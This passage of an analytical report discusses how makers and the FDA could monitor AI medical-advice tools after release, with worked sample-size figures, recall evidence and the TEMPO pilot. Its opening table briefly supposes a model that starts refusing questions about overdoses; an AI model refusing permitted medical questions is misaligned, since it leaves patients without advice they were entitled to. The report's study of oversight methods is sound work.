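| Repeat benchmarking | The maker reruns the premarket tests and applies the original pass marks | The model starts refusing questions about overdoses | More of the users are over 75 |
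| Clinician review of sampled cases | Independent clinicians read real conversations | Bad advice on a kind of case the maker never tested | A rare error outside the sample |
| Drift detection | Software tracks users' ages, their symptoms and the urgency levels they get | A sudden influx of older users | A few more emergencies marked as routine |

Repeating a benchmark after release is cheap and exposes no patients to risk. Innolitics explains that the premarket assessment becomes the baseline for later tests. But the maker wrote or collected the test cases before release, so they represent the patients it expected then. The tool in the pensioners example would get the same score every time.

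Reviewers of real conversations can find problems that nobody thought to test for. But they can't see what a patient left out, and a conversation usually ends before anyone knows the diagnosis. If a model tells a man he has a muscle strain, a reviewer can judge whether that was a reasonable answer to what he typed. To learn whether he was having a heart attack, the maker would have to contact him or obtain his records.

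Drift detection is quick because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but it can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose the tool recognises 98% of its 200 daily emergencies and also sends 10% of the other 9,800 users to hospital, giving 196 + 980 = 1,176 urgent answers a day. If it starts missing 4% of emergencies instead of 2%, the total falls to 1,172. Chance alone commonly moves the daily total by about 30, so the drop would go unnoticed. A jump in the average age of users, however, would be obvious within days, and the maker could then send a batch of older people's conversations to the clinicians.

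The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. A second language model could read all 10,000 conversations every day, which would not be practical for a team of clinicians. As with grading benchmarks, the model would be better at choosing which conversations clinicians should read than at making the final judgement.

The agency is also asking who should do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter lists manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies as candidates. A manufacturer and a hospital need each other's data to measure missed emergencies well, because the manufacturer has the conversations and the hospital has the diagnoses.

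RAPS reports that in 2024 FDA's outside advisers discussed periodic review of chat transcripts and a central database of errors, sorted by level. A shared database could help small companies a great deal if their tools fail in similar ways. If ten companies build tools on the same model and each tool handles 39 emergencies a month, together they have 390 cases to examine after one month. Each company alone would need ten months to collect that many.

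### Detecting a rise from 2% to 4%

How many cases do the clinicians have to read? Suppose the patients' version missed 2% of emergencies in premarket testing, and the maker wants to know if the rate reaches 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A standard formula gives the number of emergencies it needs to review:

*n* = [1.645√(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842√(0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

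The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 80% chance of detecting the change. Among 390 emergencies, the maker would expect about eight misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at 13 misses.

Only one conversation in 50 is an emergency, so a random sample needs about 20,000 conversations to include about 400 emergencies. At three minutes each, reading them would take 1,000 hours. Reading only the conversations the tool marked as urgent would take less time, but it would find no missed emergencies, because those are all in the conversations the tool didn't mark.

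The delay also puts patients at risk, because at 4% the full service misses four more emergencies a day than it did at 2%. The table compares three ways to collect the 390 cases.

| Review plan | Conversations read per day | Time needed | Extra emergencies missed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the full service | 200 | 98 days | About 390 |
| Sample from conversations picked by a filter | 200 | 11 days | About 43 |
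| Every conversation in a limited launch of 1,000 a day | 1,000 | 20 days | About 8 |

The filter in the second row selects a tenth of all conversations, such as those that mention chest pain or trouble breathing, and that tenth contains 90% of the emergencies. Clinicians then read about 2,200 conversations instead of 20,000. The other 10% of emergencies may involve people who describe their symptoms in unusual ways, and these may be the same people the tool misses. Clinicians should therefore also read some of the conversations that the filter left out.

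The limited launch does best because clinicians read every conversation. The number of extra misses before detection is roughly eight divided by the share of emergencies reviewed, so reviewing one emergency in 50 leads to about 400 extra misses, compared with about eight when all are reviewed. If the clinicians read each conversation the same day, they may also be able to call a patient back in time.

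In practice the maker would need more cases than this, because it would check repeatedly. If it ran a separate check every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the false-alarm chance to 0.5% per check would cut the yearly chance to about 6%, but raise the number of emergencies needed per check from 390 to about 690.

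Detecting a problem in one group of patients takes even longer. If people over 75 account for a fifth of the emergencies, a random sample must be five times as large to detect the same rise among them. The maker could use a smaller sample by deliberately including a higher proportion of people over 75, provided that it asks users their age.

### The case for less certainty before release

The FDA asks in the discussion paper whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring. Covington reads this as a sign that the agency may be open to moving some of the work to after release.

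Innolitics makes the fullest case for relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after release, a trade it proposed to the FDA's advisers in 2024. A premarket study examines one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch. The company has to pay for it before the product earns anything, and the cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers later versions and the people who use them, and the company can pay for it out of sales. Innolitics argues that the FDA would therefore end up with more evidence.

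Anyone who objects to the trade also has to count the people who would go without advice during a delay. Suppose a good version of the example tool would persuade 20 people a day with an emergency to go to hospital instead of staying at home. If a study delayed the tool's release by six months, about 3,600 people would not get that advice.

But nobody knows before testing that the tool is good, and relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring is safe only if monitoring finds harm quickly and the FDA then acts on it. The FDA should also consider how much information it would lose, which depends on how much it learns from premarket studies now.

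### How much premarket studies tell the FDA now

Innolitics is right that a study covers one version, but most AI-enabled devices have had no public study of patients' health. Lunde's search found one for only three of 1,357 devices. Of the 34 registered trials it found, 28 had accuracy or another indirect measure as their main endpoint, and nine had fewer than 100 participants. In radiology, which accounts for most AI-enabled devices, only three of 1,059 had a registered trial.

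The FDA has been clearing devices on limited clinical evidence for years, and the evidence that would come from monitoring them after release has mostly not appeared in public. Of the 1,357 devices, 12 had trial results posted in the registry and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Supporters of accepting less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards could say that the FDA therefore has little to lose, but I think these figures count at least as much against them.

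The search probably missed some follow-up studies because it was not designed to find them. The researchers identified trials through links in the FDA's summaries, which companies write before clearance. A trial that began after clearance would appear only if their separate search of medical publications caught it. Companies may also monitor their products without publishing the results. Still, a company with good results on its patients' health would have a strong reason to publish them.

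Lunde suggests that companies don't do more monitoring because investors reward clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not anyone has shown that it improves health. A trial after clearance therefore costs money and can only endanger a product that already sells. Since companies have little financial reason to monitor their devices, the FDA would have to make monitoring a condition of keeping them on the market.

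The one-version argument is also weaker than it seems, because the first patients use the first version. A test on 390 stored emergency cases gives the maker as much statistical information as a review of 390 live ones, and nobody gets hurt if the tool fails. It makes sense to leave until after release only what the maker can't learn from stored cases, such as how frightened people describe their symptoms and whether they follow the tool's advice.

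### How quickly problems come to light

The best evidence on how soon problems appear comes from recalls, in which a maker corrects a device or removes it from use. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* covered 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that 60 of these devices had a total of 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

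In the study, 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, but this figure probably makes detection look faster than it is. Many of the devices were new, and a device authorised in early 2024 could not yet have had a recall in its third year. Recalls were uncommon overall, but the study can't count faults that nobody has found, so the low number is reassuring only if people were looking for them.

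Most of the recalls involved products without clinical validation. This fits the idea that testing before release prevents some failures, but it is weak evidence on its own. If most products lacked validation, most recalls would involve such products even if testing prevented no failures.

Lunde reports that more than half of US hospitals had deployed Epic's sepsis tool, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. These failures were large enough that a hospital could have found them by comparing a few hundred alerts with final diagnoses, which shows that wide use of a tool doesn't guarantee that anyone is monitoring it.

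Monitoring can be quick, but only if someone funds enough review. In the worked example, there were about 390 extra missed emergencies when a small sample was reviewed, compared with eight under full review of a limited launch. A promise to monitor means little until the maker specifies how many cases it will review, how soon, and what result will make it stop.

### Whether the FDA would act

The FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already allows it to authorise a device while questions about effectiveness remain, if data collected afterwards can answer them. Lenz, who advises device companies, writes that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to do this. She says that if it does so for generative AI, it might take a similar approach to other types of device.

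One possible reason for the reluctance is that refusing a product is much easier than withdrawing it. Before release, the maker has to persuade the FDA. After release, the FDA would have to overcome resistance from patients who like the product, hospitals that have built it into their work, and the company that earns revenue from it. A reviewer who expects withdrawal to fail therefore has good reason to ask for the evidence before release.

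A clearance also doesn't expire if the evidence is never produced. Tinglong Dai, who worked on the recall study, suggested a process for revoking clearances after five years if a device has no public clinical data, no validation after release and no proof that it works in practice, Healthcare Dive reported. That is a long time for software, and the example tool might be on its fifth model by then. Healthcare Dive also reported that the FDA had still not finalised three draft guidances from 2023 meant to strengthen the 510(k) programme, including one on when a maker needs clinical data.

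Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority. Without it, the FDA could have a maker's promise and worrying data but no clear power to demand more than the ordinary rules require. The FDA does have powers over devices that are dangerous or break the rules, but it is debatable whether a rise from 2% to 4% would qualify, and the maker's lawyers would contest it.

The FDA could avoid much of that argument by deciding the consequences of a dangerous fault in advance. The authorisation for the patients' version could state that if reviewers find 13 misses among 390 emergencies, the tool must stop marking anything as routine until the maker has found the cause. The restriction would then take effect automatically, and the maker would have to justify lifting it.

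With conditions like these, I think the trade-off is reasonable for products whose errors are mild, quick to show up and correctable, such as an app that explains a diagnosis a doctor has already made. It is a poor trade-off for a tool that tells people with chest pain whether to stay at home, because the errors are severe, the maker often can't see them, and a benchmark could have caught many of them without involving patients.

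### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a version of this trade in its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, which it announced in December 2025. It began taking statements of interest in January 2026. *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the pilot as a route to using digital health devices before authorisation.

The "CMS" is the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. TEMPO is tied to a new Medicare payment model called ACCESS, which covers four groups of long-term conditions:

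- early heart, kidney and metabolic risks, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes
- established diabetes, chronic kidney disease and artery disease
- chronic musculoskeletal pain
- depression and anxiety

ACCESS pays organisations based on whether patients reach defined health goals rather than how many services they receive (Cooley, *Will TEMPO Accelerate Your Market Access and Reimbursement?*, 2025). Its first participants started on 5 July 2026, and later groups can join from January 2027, with applications open until 2033 (Alston & Bird, 2026).

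#### The terms

A maker in TEMPO can offer its device to ACCESS patients without the marketing authorisation the device would normally need. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires the maker to be based in the United States and have a finished product. Patients must use the device as part of clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, and it must not present a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers for each group of medical conditions, so roughly 40 at most.

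In return, the maker collects data on how the device performs and reports to the FDA at agreed intervals, for which the agency gives the example of every six months. The reports could cover adverse events, new risks and progress. The FDA expects each maker eventually to use the data to apply for ordinary authorisation, on a timetable the two discuss. The pilot's protection doesn't extend to offering the device for the same purpose outside ACCESS.

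Besides an exemption from premarket review, a company may ask the FDA not to enforce the rules on investigational devices, informed consent and ethics board review. The first patients to use an unproven product are in effect helping to test it, so relaxing the consent rules is harder to defend than relaxing paperwork requirements. There seems to be no good reason not to require makers to tell patients that the FDA has not yet authorised the device, since this would take only one sentence.

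#### The companies

Dexcom became the first participant in FDA's digital health pilot on 22 July 2026. Its programme lets patients and clinicians track glucose and nutrition and receive tailored guidance (FDA, 2026). It is also meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, which brings it fairly close to diagnosis. Selected devices are exempt from certain premarket requirements while their makers gather data through Medicare, according to *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026).

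By early September there were four participants. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a blog post that appears to draw on reporting by the health news site STAT, lists the other three as Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind.

It isn't clear how many of the four products use generative AI. Limbic's voice agent presumably does, since it holds therapy conversations by telephone. Dexcom has had a generative AI feature in its wellness software since 2024, but the FDA's announcement refers only to "AI insights". Yesil Science presents the pilot as a response to generative AI without describing what Cadence's or SonderMind's products do. TEMPO is open to digital health devices in general, so a company's participation isn't evidence that its product contains a language model.

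#### The criticism

The main complaint that Yesil Science reports is that the companies largely define their own safety limits and decide which patients shouldn't use their products. This is partly fair, because each company proposes its own performance goals and plan for reducing risks. But the FDA asks for safety data and considers the plan before it selects a company.

ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* points out that the FDA has not defined the threshold for serious risk or specified how much evidence a company needs to enter TEMPO. This matters for a therapy agent like Limbic's because some people who talk to it about depression will be suicidal, and a bad answer could contribute to a death. Supervision by a clinician reduces the danger, but how much depends on whether the clinician hears about the call that day or at the next appointment.

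Reports every six months would also be too slow to catch some faults. If the example tool's miss rate doubled just after one report, it could miss more than 700 extra emergencies before the next. A company can check its own data more often, and the FDA could require it to.

The patients' version of the example tool almost certainly couldn't join TEMPO, because it deals with emergencies, works without a clinician and isn't limited to the conditions in ACCESS. TEMPO therefore tests the trade where it is most likely to succeed, among supervised patients with long-term illnesses whose blood pressure or glucose a clinic can measure. Success with these patients would be weak evidence that the trade would work for a tool used by people with chest pain.

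Even for long-term illness, the results may be hard to interpret. People tend to join a blood pressure programme when their readings are unusually high, and some of those readings would fall without treatment. A clinic that earns more when patients improve may call them more often, or prefer patients who are likely to do well. If a company compares its results only with a fixed goal, it could attribute all of these effects to the device. A comparison with similar ACCESS patients who don't have the device would be much more convincing.

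Some in the industry want more arrangements of this kind. According to Pennic, the telehealth lobby ATA Action asked for federal-state "sandboxes" in its October comments. Sandboxes usually let companies try out products under relaxed rules and closer supervision. If Dexcom follows the six-month schedule that the FDA gives as an example, its first interim report will be due around January 2027.
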